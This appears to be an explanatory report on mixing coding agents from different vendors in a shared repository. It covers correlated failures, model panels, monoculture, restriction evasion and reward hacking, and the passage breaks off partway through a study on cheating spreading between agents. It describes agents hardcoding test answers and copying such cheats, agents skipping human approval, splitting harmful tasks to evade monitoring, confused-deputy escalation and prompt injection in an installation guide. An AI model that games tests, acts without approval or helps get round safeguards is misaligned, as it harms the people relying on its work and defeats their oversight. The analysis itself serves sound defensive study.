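Self-preference is a tendency to rate one's own output above equally good work by others. If agents had this bias, they would review their own vendor's code too leniently, which would be a good reason to use a reviewer from another vendor. But self-preference is hard to distinguish from good judgement. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that is much better than its rival may be right to choose its own answer every time.

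In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) tested for self-preference by having several models judge the same pairs of short Python programs without being told who wrote them. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own program over DeepSeek-V3's 75% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Claude's program 63% of the time, and DeepSeek chose it 64% of the time. Claude therefore seemed to favour its own work by about 12 percentage points.

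But much of Claude's preference for its own code was a preference for well-documented code. Claude's programs usually explained what they did, and Claude also tended to choose the documented program when judging programs by two other models. When the researchers removed comments and documentation and standardised the variable names, Claude's self-preference disappeared. The other three pairs of models showed no clear self-preference. Models were also barely better than chance at telling whether a single program was their own.

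These programs were only 7 to 20 lines long on average, and most of the models were small. The models also weren't told who had written the code. In a real repository, an agent may see its own name on a commit, and an agent that reviews its work in the same conversation can see the whole history. We can therefore learn little from this experiment about how lenient agents are towards code they know is their own.

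Public reviews on GitHub also show no sign that agents are lenient toward their own product's work. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb compared how four agents reviewed pull requests from their own product and from other products. Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q left an average of 58% to 65% more comments on their own product's pull requests, while Codex left about the same number on both. However, the pull requests from the agents' own products may have been larger or more complicated, and more comments don't necessarily mean a stricter review. Different products may also run the same model.

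In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, each agent broke the other's correct drafts about twice as often as its own. This could be self-preference, since a model may leave a familiar solution alone and rewrite an unfamiliar one. But the counts are small, and the two agents had solved different sets of problems. Recent evidence doesn't rule out self-preference in code review, but it gives little reason to pay for a second vendor just to avoid it.

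### When running the tests does more

Access to a decisive test can matter more than which vendor the reviewer comes from. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Django was supposed to reject any value other than `True` or `False` for a certain setting. An agent added a check that the value was in `(True, False)`. This looks correct, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the check lets 1 through. A reviewer from any vendor could miss this, but a test that tries the value 1 would reveal the error.

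Guo and colleagues kept each reviewer the same and changed the evidence it received about patches written by GPT-5.4. They first gave six fairly weak models an unchecked, organised summary of each patch and its possible omissions. When they added the results of the project's official tests, five of the six caught more faulty patches and rejected fewer correct ones. Two of them, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, judged all 122 patches correctly.

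This is a best case, because the same tests also determined which patches counted as correct. Projects rarely have complete tests for a feature an agent has just written. With automatically generated tests and other checks instead, the reviewer caught 76% of faulty patches but also rejected 66% of correct ones. Most of those false alarms occurred when the checks were inconclusive and the model had to use its own judgement.

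A reviewer that can run code may rarely do so, or may test the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues' agents ran code in only 8% of their steps. Farrag let Codex run code while reviewing 300 short programs, and it did so for 171 of them. For 168 of those, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and tested only that, but a passing test of the corrected version doesn't show that the original was wrong. Codex accepted no faulty programs but rejected 18% of the correct ones.

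AI reviewers can miss bugs even when they can write and run their own tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude 5.5 models review 55 faulty Django patches that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of them at low effort and 45% at high effort. For 32 of the patches, the failure may concern something the original request did not clearly ask for, so the true error rate is uncertain. All the reviewers were Claude models, so the study did not measure how many of the accepted patches an equally strong model from another vendor would have rejected.

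Tests would serve the club better than a second vendor's review wherever someone can state the right answer in advance. A test that books a court for an hour and checks that the bill is £8 would catch the £480 bill no matter which agent caused it, and would catch it again if a later change brought it back. The club should run such tests on the submitted code before asking another agent to review it. Neither a test nor a second vendor can settle an unclear rule, such as the one for bookings that end at eleven.

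A second vendor's review is most likely to be worth paying for when the tests pass but might not cover the change, a missed bug would be expensive, and the second model is at least as strong as the author's. It makes more sense for a team that already pays for two reviews than for one that hasn't yet tried a new session, higher effort or a request for more findings. The tutorials in Song's experiment suggest an outside model may be especially useful for documentation, such as the instructions that tell members how to cancel. If the only available outside reviewer is weaker than the author, the club would do better to use its comments as ideas for new tests than to let it rewrite the code.

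## When does mixing models make a workspace safer?

Mixing models makes a workspace safer when a harmful change has to get past both agents, but it can make it less safe when either agent can do the damage alone. Agents that fail on different tasks seldom fail together, but there are more tasks on which at least one of them fails.

### Two agents and one serious fault

Suppose the tennis club's two agents both work on every change to the payment code. Each fails on a given change with probability 0.05, either by writing code that exposes members' card details or by approving such code. If their failures are independent, both agents fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the changes, and at least one fails on 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0025 = 0.0975. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they fail on the same changes, and both figures are 0.05.

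Real pairs usually fall in between. With these failure rates, Gorbett and colleagues' formula for shared errors becomes 0.0025 + 0.0475φ, where φ is the phi correlation. The chance that at least one agent fails is 0.0975 − 0.0475φ.

| Phi correlation | Both agents fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 0.2 | 1.20% | 8.80% |
| 0.4 | 2.15% | 7.85% |
| 0.6 | 3.10% | 6.90% |
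| 1 (identical faults) | 5.00% | 5.00% |

If B must approve A's code before the merge, card details leak only when both agents fail. Lowering the correlation between their failures from 0.4 to 0.2 then cuts the risk from 2.15% to 1.20%. But if both agents write straight into the main version, one agent's failure is enough to cause a leak, and the same change raises the risk from 7.85% to 8.80%. The decrease equals the increase because the two risks add up to 10% at any correlation.

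Correlation matters less for ordinary bugs. If every fault costs the club about the same to repair, the expected cost depends only on the average number of faults, which is the same in every row.

The benefit of switching vendors may also be modest. Gorbett and colleagues found that correlation dropped from 0.36 to 0.30 across model families. In the club's case, that drop would reduce the chance that both agents fail from 1.96% to 1.68%. Having any second agent check the code makes a much bigger difference, since A alone fails 5% of the time.

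The second agent's own failure rate can matter more than the correlation between the two agents' failures. If A fails on 5% of changes and B independently fails on 20% instead of 5%, both fail on 1% of changes and at least one fails on 24%. B would still be useful for checking A's changes, but letting B write unchecked would be dangerous.

### When one agent reviews the other

The calculation treats writing a flaw and missing one as equally likely, but the two tasks have different failure rates. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) adapts Eckhardt and Lee's model to this case. The chance that a flaw escapes is the author's average rate of writing flaws times the reviewer's average rate of missing them, plus the covariance between the two rates. The covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to miss flaws where the author tends to write them.

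Ghanem proposes measuring this by comparing how often the reviewer misses the author's flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. Suppose the author, A, writes a flaw in 5% of its changes, and the reviewer, B, misses 60% of A's flaws but 40% of flaws planted by someone else. The ratio is 1.5, and 3% of A's changes end up with an undetected flaw, instead of the 2% expected from B's 40% miss rate. A team would have to repeat the measurement whenever either vendor updated its model.

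The fact that agents come from different vendors is weak evidence that this ratio is low. According to Ghanem, changing vendors mainly changes the training procedure and sometimes the underlying model. The agents still share much of their training data, and they use the same instruction file and specification from the club. A compiler or memory checker doesn't share a language model's blind spots, but it detects only the kinds of fault it was built for.

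A second reviewer can also block more correct changes. If A and B each object to 5% of correct changes and either objection blocks the merge, 9.75% of correct changes are blocked when their false alarms are independent. Using different models raises this rate for the same reason that it catches more faults, which is that their mistakes overlap less. For payment code, the club would probably accept the delay.

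B's permissions matter too. If B can edit the code as well as review it, its review protects the club from A's faults, but B's own faults can enter the code unchecked. The club gets the benefit of B's review without this added risk only if B can comment on and block changes but not make them, or if A or someone else checks B's edits.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

With more than two models, a team might let them vote. The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. Suppose there are k judges, each judge's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ̄. The average of the k errors then has variance

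(σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

The average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent votes a panel of nine models from seven families was worth. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

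All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority answer was right 72% of the time, while Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached 94%. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of questions:

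| Task | Panel correct | Best single judge correct | Effective votes of nine models | Effective votes of ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 | 5.79 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 | 4.78 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 | 4.03 |
| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 1.99 | not measured |

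The best single judge clearly beat the panel on three of the four sets and tied with it on the fourth. A panel may still be useful as a safeguard against choosing a weak judge, because a team can't identify the best one without questions whose answers it already knows.

The human panels look about twice as independent as the models, but this may overstate how independent people's errors are. The human majority also set the answer key, so any mistake that most annotators shared counted as correct.

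Choosing models from different vendors didn't make their errors independent. The three most correlated pairs were all from different vendors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families gave 1.93 effective votes, slightly fewer than the 2.09 that seven judges with the average correlation would give. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

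None of these tasks involved code, and Kohli warns that errors in code review may be either more or less correlated. The models are also more than a year old. The formula applies to code, but the figure of 2.18 may not.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Instead of taking a vote, a team could send each question to the model that seems best suited to it, or ask several models to write a program and keep the version that looks best. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) describes a limit on all such methods. If every model gets a question wrong, no choice among their answers can be right, so if this happens on a share β of the questions, accuracy can't exceed 1 − β.

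Chen measured β with up to 67 models from 21 providers:

| Task | Models | Every model wrong | Best single model | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Hard programming problems | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Multiple-choice science | 52 | 0 of 130 | 84.6% | 100% |

The science result depends on the question format. When Chen asked 79 of the same questions without the answer options, there were 10 (12.7%) that every model got wrong. With only a few options and 52 models, at least one model is likely to guess correctly, but that doesn't help a team that can't tell which model was right. Writing code is more like answering without options. However, the code figure is based on only five problems, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 18%.

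Reaching the limit requires knowing which model to trust on each question. On an easier set with 15 models, perfect choices would have raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the best single model. A selector Chen trained gained about half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini, given a description of each model's strengths, picked the same top model every time. Choosing is easier for developers because they can test the competing programs first.

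Pairwise correlations can't reveal β once there are three or more models. Consider two groups of three models, each answering four questions:

| Question | Who fails in the first group | Who fails in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, each model fails on two of the four questions and each pair fails together on one, so the correlation between every pair's failures is zero. In the first group, at least one model answers each question correctly, but in the second, every model fails on question 1. The second group still does better under majority voting if models that fail on a question give the same wrong answer. Its majority is then right on three questions, compared with only one in the first group.

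The error also appears in real data. A standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.3% of the mathematics questions, less than half the observed rate. The calculation for the club's two agents doesn't have this problem, because two models' failure rates and the correlation between them determine exactly how often both fail.

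Chen's limit applies to choosing among finished answers. An author who rewrites code after a reviewer's comment or a failed test may produce a solution that no model gave at first.

### Choosing which models to combine

A diverse group can do worse than its best member when the others are much weaker. Chen took every group of three from 15 models and compared the majority answer with the best model's answer. On average, the majority did 10 percentage points worse on hard questions and 2 points worse on easier ones. When Chen mixed models of similar accuracy, voting beat repeated answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. The advantage was smaller on mathematics and could have been due to chance.

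Results in medical diagnosis are similar. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) reports that teams combining OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models found diagnoses that single-vendor teams missed. On one dataset, though, the mixed team did no better overall than the OpenAI team, because Gemini and Claude sometimes outvoted an OpenAI model that had the right answer.

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had models from three vendors read official web pages about chemicals and list the hazard warnings. On pages with several warnings, GPT-5-mini never failed in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69, and a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 70. The majority answer failed once. Voting was far more reliable than using the Qwen model alone, but not clearly better than using GPT-5-mini alone. The test covered only nine chemicals,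 so the difference between the vote and GPT-5-mini could easily be chance.

Voting also requires software to combine the answers, and that software can fail. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if it failed 5% of the time, the vote over these three models would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. Adding more agents can't bring the system's failure rate below the software's own. In a repository, this software could be a merge script or a judge model like the one in GitHub's VS Code preview.

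Adding a weak partner can make a system look more diverse without making it much more reliable. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) paired a program written by a person with one written by a small local model. The pair scored an improvement factor of more than 2.9 million because the two programs' failures rarely overlapped, but nearly all of the pair's reliability came from the person's program.

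Measuring how differently models behave may work better than counting vendors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured the similarity of two models' answers by how well the answers compressed together, since a compression program can reuse patterns that texts share. On other tests, groups of five models chosen for low similarity gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. The improvement was modest, and they did not test agents or tool use, but a team could make the same measurement without knowing how any vendor trained its model.

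### Identical agents make identical choices

Identical agents can cause trouble even without making errors, by making the same reasonable choice at the same time. In an early version of its game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents with the same model at once, and 18 of them created a branch called `mvp-game-loop`. A shared repository can have only one branch with that name, so the others have to choose new names or risk overwriting each other's work.

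Other experiments produced similar results. When asked to write a short story on any subject, several agents in several runs titled their first one "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half built either a compiler or an image renderer. They could talk to each other, but they still ran into similar failures. In a repeated game where players could cooperate or betray each other, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other in the same round.

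All of these agents were Claudes with nearly identical instructions. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, partly because they will have different histories. A team can create some of that variety without a second vendor. For example, when Anthropic looked for security flaws in open-source software, agents working separately found 21 and a coordinated group using the same model found 266, with only 12 in common. Part of the difference arose because the separate agents were assigned sections of code, while the group could search anywhere.

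In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how much a different model helps. They asked 16 models and about 300 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a number, without communicating with each other. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

| Instruction | Two copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
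|---|---|---|---|
| Name anything | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| Match the other participant | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| Differ from the other participant | 27% | 8% | 4% |

Agents sharing a repository sometimes need to make the same choice and sometimes need to make different ones. If two agents each have to guess whether `length` means hours or minutes, matching guesses prevent a wrong bill, so two copies of one model have the advantage. If they are choosing which bug to fix, they should pick different ones, and two different models do better. A clear specification and a list of claimed tasks reduce the need to guess in either case.

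Agreement among agents is also only as reliable as their information. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside random traders. Adding copies brought the price closer to the asset's true value when their information was accurate, but pushed it further away when they all read the same false commentary. In a market made up entirely of copies, the average error was five to seven times that of random traders.

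These markets did not mix models, so they don't show whether a second vendor would have helped. In a separate test of seven models, more capable models behaved more alike, even after Ross and colleagues accounted for how the models responded to the true value. Sharing a provider made no significant difference to how alike the models behaved.

### What variety costs

Using one model everywhere also has advantages. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine the case of many employers using one hiring algorithm and conclude that the dangers are smaller than critics suggest. They accept that several equally good algorithms can draw on more information than one, but point out that problems may be easier to find and fix when every decision comes from the same system. For example, if the club uses only agent A and discovers that A mishandles time zones, one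 new instruction or test can address the problem in all of A's work. With several agents, the club first has to work out which one wrote the faulty code and whether the others make the same mistake.

Each additional agent also has its own policy on what to refuse and its own settings, which someone has to keep up to date. After each update, the club would need to check that both agents were still blocked from the payment password.

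Adding a model can also add an unwanted behaviour that the others lack. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) describes a system in which small open models propose answers and score each other's. On a test of manipulative behaviour, the combination did better than its members in four of six categories. But it scored 0.741 for slipping extra content into responses, compared with 0.136 for one member, GPT-OSS, alone (lower is better). The paper considers this extra content harmless, but unrequested additions would be harder to dismiss in an agent that edits payment code.

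Each vendor's harness adds another program with its own updates, passwords and security flaws. Suppose each harness has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could use this year. If flaws are independent, the chance that at least one harness has such a flaw is 5% with one vendor, 9.75% with two and 14.3% with three. One compromised agent may be enough to put the whole workspace at risk, because it can change files that all the others read.

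This limits how far an argument from computer security applies. As Ghanem recounts, security researchers warned in 2003 that relying on one operating system would let a single flaw affect a huge number of computers. Using different operating systems reduces that risk because the computers are separate. A company with ten repositories could get the same protection by using agent A in five and agent B in the other five, so that a flaw in either agent's harness would expose only half of them. If it gave both agents write access to all ten, a flaw in either harness would expose every repository.

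## Can one agent's restrictions be evaded through another?

A person can sometimes get around one agent's restrictions by using another, because the restrictions apply to an agent and not to the files it shares. The person might take a refused request to a more permissive agent, split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, or use one agent to change another's settings. Attackers have split tasks this way in at least one real campaign, but all of its agents ran on Claude. Nobody seems to have measured how often any of this happens with agents from different vendors in a shared repository.

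### Why restrictions don't carry over

A vendor's policy takes effect only when that vendor's model processes the request, and a harness's permissions apply only to its own agent. Sharing a file does not extend either restriction to another agent.

Suppose a volunteer at a tennis club asks agent A for a script that collects every member's phone number for a sponsor. A refuses because the members never agreed to this. The refusal is recorded only in A's conversation, not in the repository, so agent B has no record of it when the volunteer sends B the same request.

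Permissions have a similar gap. The club wanted to protect the payment password, but its block only stops A from reading the password file. B can still read that file, and if B happens to print the password in a test log, A can read it there without breaking any rule.

Let R_A and R_B be the sets of requests that agents A and B refuse, and P_A and P_B the sets of actions their harnesses permit. If a user can choose freely between the agents, a request is blocked only if both refuse it (R_A ∩ R_B), and an action is permitted if either harness permits it (P_A ∪ P_B). For example, if A refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and B refuses 70, the number that both refuse is between 50 and 70. Adding another agent cannot make the workspace stricter in this sense unless something outside the agents, such as the server that hosts the repository, applies the same rule to all of them.

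### Choosing the most permissive agent

Switching to another agent takes no technical skill, and vendors' policies differ enough to make it worth trying. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Models trained in such different ways may well respond differently to a borderline request. Vendors also add different protections around their models. Anderson notes that Claude Fable has classifiers, separate filters that try to block every request in the most dangerous fields, whereas models that anyone can download rely on their own refusals.

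Published policies are a poor guide to which agent is more permissive, because models don't always follow them. OpenAI writes that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). A user can instead ask both agents, which takes a minute.

Switching agents is often legitimate. If A refuses to test the club's own login page for weaknesses and B agrees, the club gets a useful security check that A was too cautious to provide. The repository looks much the same whether the volunteer worked around a mistaken refusal or a justified one, so a ban on switching would block a lot of ordinary work.

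### Dividing a task

Suppose someone at the club wants to know which members' homes will be empty. Both agents would probably refuse if asked directly. But A might build a page that shows when each member has a court booked, and B might export home addresses for a newsletter. Each request is ordinary, and only the person who combines the results knows their purpose.

The GTG-1002 espionage campaign shows that attackers do divide tasks. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a hacking group had used Claude to break into other organisations' systems. According to Anderson, the group had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking subtasks, then gave these to other Claude agents, and Anthropic's monitoring didn't recognise the attack from the separate subtasks. Anthropic also reported that the attackers had posed as a security firm doing legitimate tests, so we can't tell how much of their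 success came from dividing the work and how much came from the lie.

The campaign needed only one vendor, so this kind of evasion doesn't require mixing vendors, but mixing them could make it harder to detect. All of GTG-1002's work with Claude passed through Anthropic's service, so one company could in principle connect the parts. If the club's intruder asks A for the bookings and B for the addresses, neither vendor has the full record. Anderson cites Makins and colleagues, who found that monitoring each agent's activity separately fails against divided tasks even when the records aren't split between vendors.

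### Changing what governs another agent

Kaplan (2026) writes in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* that agents can also weaken each other's security settings, and that this remains a problem even as they get better at protecting their own. Such a change can affect everyone who later uses the weakened agent, including people who have never asked it for anything harmful.

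### Would one permissive model be enough?

A misuser who already has a permissive model may have no use for a restricted one. If B is able and willing to write the phone-number script, A's refusal makes no difference, because the volunteer could get the script just as easily from B alone. The same is true of many other harmful tasks.

It fails when no single model is both able and willing to do the whole job. Suppose a club's records contain ten years of misspelled names and duplicate accounts, and only the stronger agent, A, can match them up.

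| Part of the job | Agent A (stronger) | Agent B (more permissive) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the records (hard, looks harmless) | does it | can't do it |
| Exporting phone numbers for the sponsor (easy, looks harmful) | refuses | does it |

Together, two agents can finish a job that neither would finish alone. How much this matters depends on the gap in ability between the strongest models and the most permissive ones. If a permissive model can do everything the misuser wants, the combination adds nothing. Some tasks also can't be divided this way, because the hard part is the part that looks harmful.

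An intruder used two vendors' models in a campaign against Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. According to a security company's analysis of more than 350 files and other traces, reported by VentureBeat, the intruder used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to process data. The intruder seems to have divided the work by ability or convenience. The reported details give no sign that the intruder turned to OpenAI to get around Claude's policy, since Claude did the work that a cautious model would have had more reason to refuse. The case leaves open whether attackers who combine vendors' models gain anything from the differences in policy.

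### What a shared workspace adds

Another problem with the objection is that the club's agents have access that a stranger lacks. A stranger with a permissive model can write a harmful change to the club's payment page but can't install it. The club's agents work under the volunteers' accounts, and some agents can run code on the server, use stored passwords or merge a pull request.

A misuser can benefit from involving an agent that would never knowingly help. Suppose agent B can write to a branch but can't publish the site, while agent A can publish it. A volunteer with access only to B could have B write a harmful change and leave it for the next routine update. A would then publish the change if it missed the problem in B's code, as reviewing agents often do.

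Computer scientists call a program in A's position a confused deputy, because it has authority and uses it on behalf of someone who doesn't. The name comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy about a compiler that had permission to update a billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its output to the same file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Nobody had broken into anything, and each permission made sense by itself. A coding agent can be misdirected in more ways than a compiler, because it can act on almost any text it reads. VentureBeat points out that an agent may also use far more of its permissions than a person would to get a job done.

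A repository can also make a harmful request look normal, because the surrounding files suggest an innocent purpose without anyone having to invent one. A model might be suspicious if a stranger asked for code that handles card numbers, but the same request is routine in the club's payment code.

How much a misuser gains from the shared workspace depends on the access they already have. A volunteer who can already publish the site and read the password gains little access from a second agent, though the agent may add skill or speed. Someone who can only propose changes, or an outsider who has taken over a minor account, gains much more. These conclusions are inferred from how permissions work, and no experiment has yet compared the same misuser with and without a second vendor's agent in the workspace.

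### What vendors tell their agents

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should treat instructions, and both try to keep models from treating text in a file as a command. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that the company sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within both. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gave files and tool outputs no authority by default, so a model should treat a command it finds there as information. Mowshowitz describes the chain of command in the October 2026 version as fundamentally unchanged.

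Anthropic takes a similar approach in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. Another AI agent can fill one of these roles, for example when it manages a project and assigns Claude part of it. Claude should treat instructions from anyone else, including those in documents, as information. If an agent passes on an approval that it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved.

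An instruction file is an awkward case under either document. It is text in a file, but the developer wants the agent to follow it, and other agents may be able to edit it.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI added a note to the October 2026 Model Spec that its models should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. If the club forbids Codex to publish the site, for example, Codex should not ask Claude Code to do it. The note doesn't stop a volunteer from giving Claude a request that Codex refused, because the Model Spec doesn't apply to the volunteer or to Anthropic's model.

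Unfinished work from another agent is harder to handle than an instruction from one. When a volunteer asks B to finish a branch that A started, B can see that the volunteer has the authority to ask. But without A's conversation, B may not know what the code is for, or whether A ran out of time or refused to continue. A rule about who may give instructions doesn't help here, because the instruction is valid and the doubt is about the purpose of the work.

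Both documents contain more general guidance that might lead an agent to ask what a suspicious branch is for. OpenAI tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise. Anthropic puts more weight on the model's overall judgement, and Claude remains responsible for its own conduct as part of a larger system. But judgement depends on information, and if the booking page and the address list both look ordinary, a careful agent from either vendor will probably finish them.

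No document covers the workspace as a whole. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* warns that interactions between systems from different developers create risks that current governance is not equipped to handle.

### Can a group of safe agents be unsafe?

A property composes if a group has it whenever each of its members does. Some safety properties compose. For example, if no agent can obtain the payment password by any route, no group of agents can either. Many other safety properties don't compose, as Anderson argues. A group may lack a property that all its members have, such as being easy to monitor, or gain a dangerous ability that none of them has. For example, the two agents that produced the club's booking page and address list could each pass a test for whether they help burglars, and still together produce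 what a burglar needs.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved that agents that are individually corrigible, or willing to accept correction or shutdown, may not be corrigible together. In their model, nobody is trying to misuse the agents. Each agent can act without asking, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. The agents and the human all want the best outcome, but only the human knows what that is, and even the human sometimes makes the wrong choice.

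An agent is individually corrigible if, when all the others are switched off, it expects waiting to turn out at least as well as acting or switching itself off. The definition for a group uses the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent finds waiting at least as good as its other options. (The definition covers only equilibria in which agents don't choose at random.)

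Whether a single agent waits depends on how confident it is. Say its estimate of an action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the human is. The agent then prefers to wait as long as

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

The agent gains more from asking the human when it is more uncertain, and less when the human makes more mistakes. If σ and β both equal 1, the agent waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

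Suppose the club's two agents each expect their own change to be worth 0.4. Each would wait if it were alone. But the changes work well together, so making both adds another 0.15. If A expects B to go ahead, A's change is worth 0.55 to it, which is above the limit, so A goes ahead without asking. B reasons the same way about A. Both agents acting is therefore an equilibrium, and the group is not corrigible even though each agent is. Without the extra 0.15, the values would just add up, and Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigible agents always form a corrigible group in that case.

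Disagreement between the agents can have the same effect. In the paper's main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. Each expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both run, agent 1's campaign gets 40% of the budget and agent 2's gets 60%. The table shows what each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
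|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48). But if both are on and agent 1 waits, the manager might run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 1 prevents this by acting, and agent 2 then does better by acting too. The only equilibrium is for both to act, although each expects a better result if both wait.

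In this example, the expected gain of 0.48 is just under the limit of 0.5, so both agents were already close to acting without asking. Agrawal and colleagues report finding the same problem with many other ways of combining the agents' payoffs, so it doesn't depend on these particular numbers. But language models may not weigh their options like the agents in the model, and the proof doesn't show how often real coding agents would stop waiting for approval.

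It is also unclear whether mixing vendors would make this more likely. The advertising example requires each agent to rate its own work above the other's, but agents have so far shown little sign of favouring their own code. However, the model has a single human in charge, while a mixed workspace may have a different developer behind each agent. Agrawal and colleagues expect several overseers to make the problem harder.

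The result also holds only if agents can act without approval. If the club's server accepts no change until a person approves it, neither agent can skip the wait, whatever it expects the other to do.

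## Does bad behaviour spread between agents through shared files?

Bad behaviour can spread through shared files, even between agents from different vendors. When one agent's shortcut passes the tests, agents that read its code often take the same shortcut, although some models almost never do. Messages that urge agents to drop their work for a new cause spread less easily, and a short warning stops most of them.

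### How a file passes on behaviour

Suppose the tennis club's agent A can't get the double-booking test to pass. It adds a line that returns the expected answer for the court and time used in the test, rather than fixing the code. This is reward hacking, which means meeting a task's measured goal with a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. The tests now pass, and a volunteer merges the change. When agent B later gets stuck on a cancellation test, it may find A's line, see that it worked, and write one like it.

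Agents can also leave each other messages in notes, commits or comments, for instance to explain a trick or ask for help with one. Outsiders can plant text too. If the club uses a free booking library, someone could edit the library's installation guide to include an instruction for coding agents to upload the project's passwords. Planting text that an agent will mistake for an instruction is called prompt injection.

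This weakens one of the main reasons for mixing vendors. Agents from different vendors make some of the same mistakes without any contact, and reading each other's work can lead them to share more. In the earlier payment-code example, each agent fails on 5% of changes, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.25%. If B copies half of A's mistakes, both fail on about 2.5%. B's separate training helps only if it makes B respond differently to what A wrote.

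### One accepted cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming task with one faulty test, so no correct solution could pass every test. Vaid told the agents not to write special code for the test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An honest agent could hand in a correct solution that failed the faulty test, or report the problem.

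OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. Vaid then put Luna agents in teams whose members could read each other's submissions from the previous round. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison could exaggerate the effect, because agents that saw a cheat may have had problems that were easier to cheat on. But the effect was just as strong when Vaid planted a cheat in the record. All 84 agents that saw it as a teammate's accepted work cheated. A single example was usually enough:

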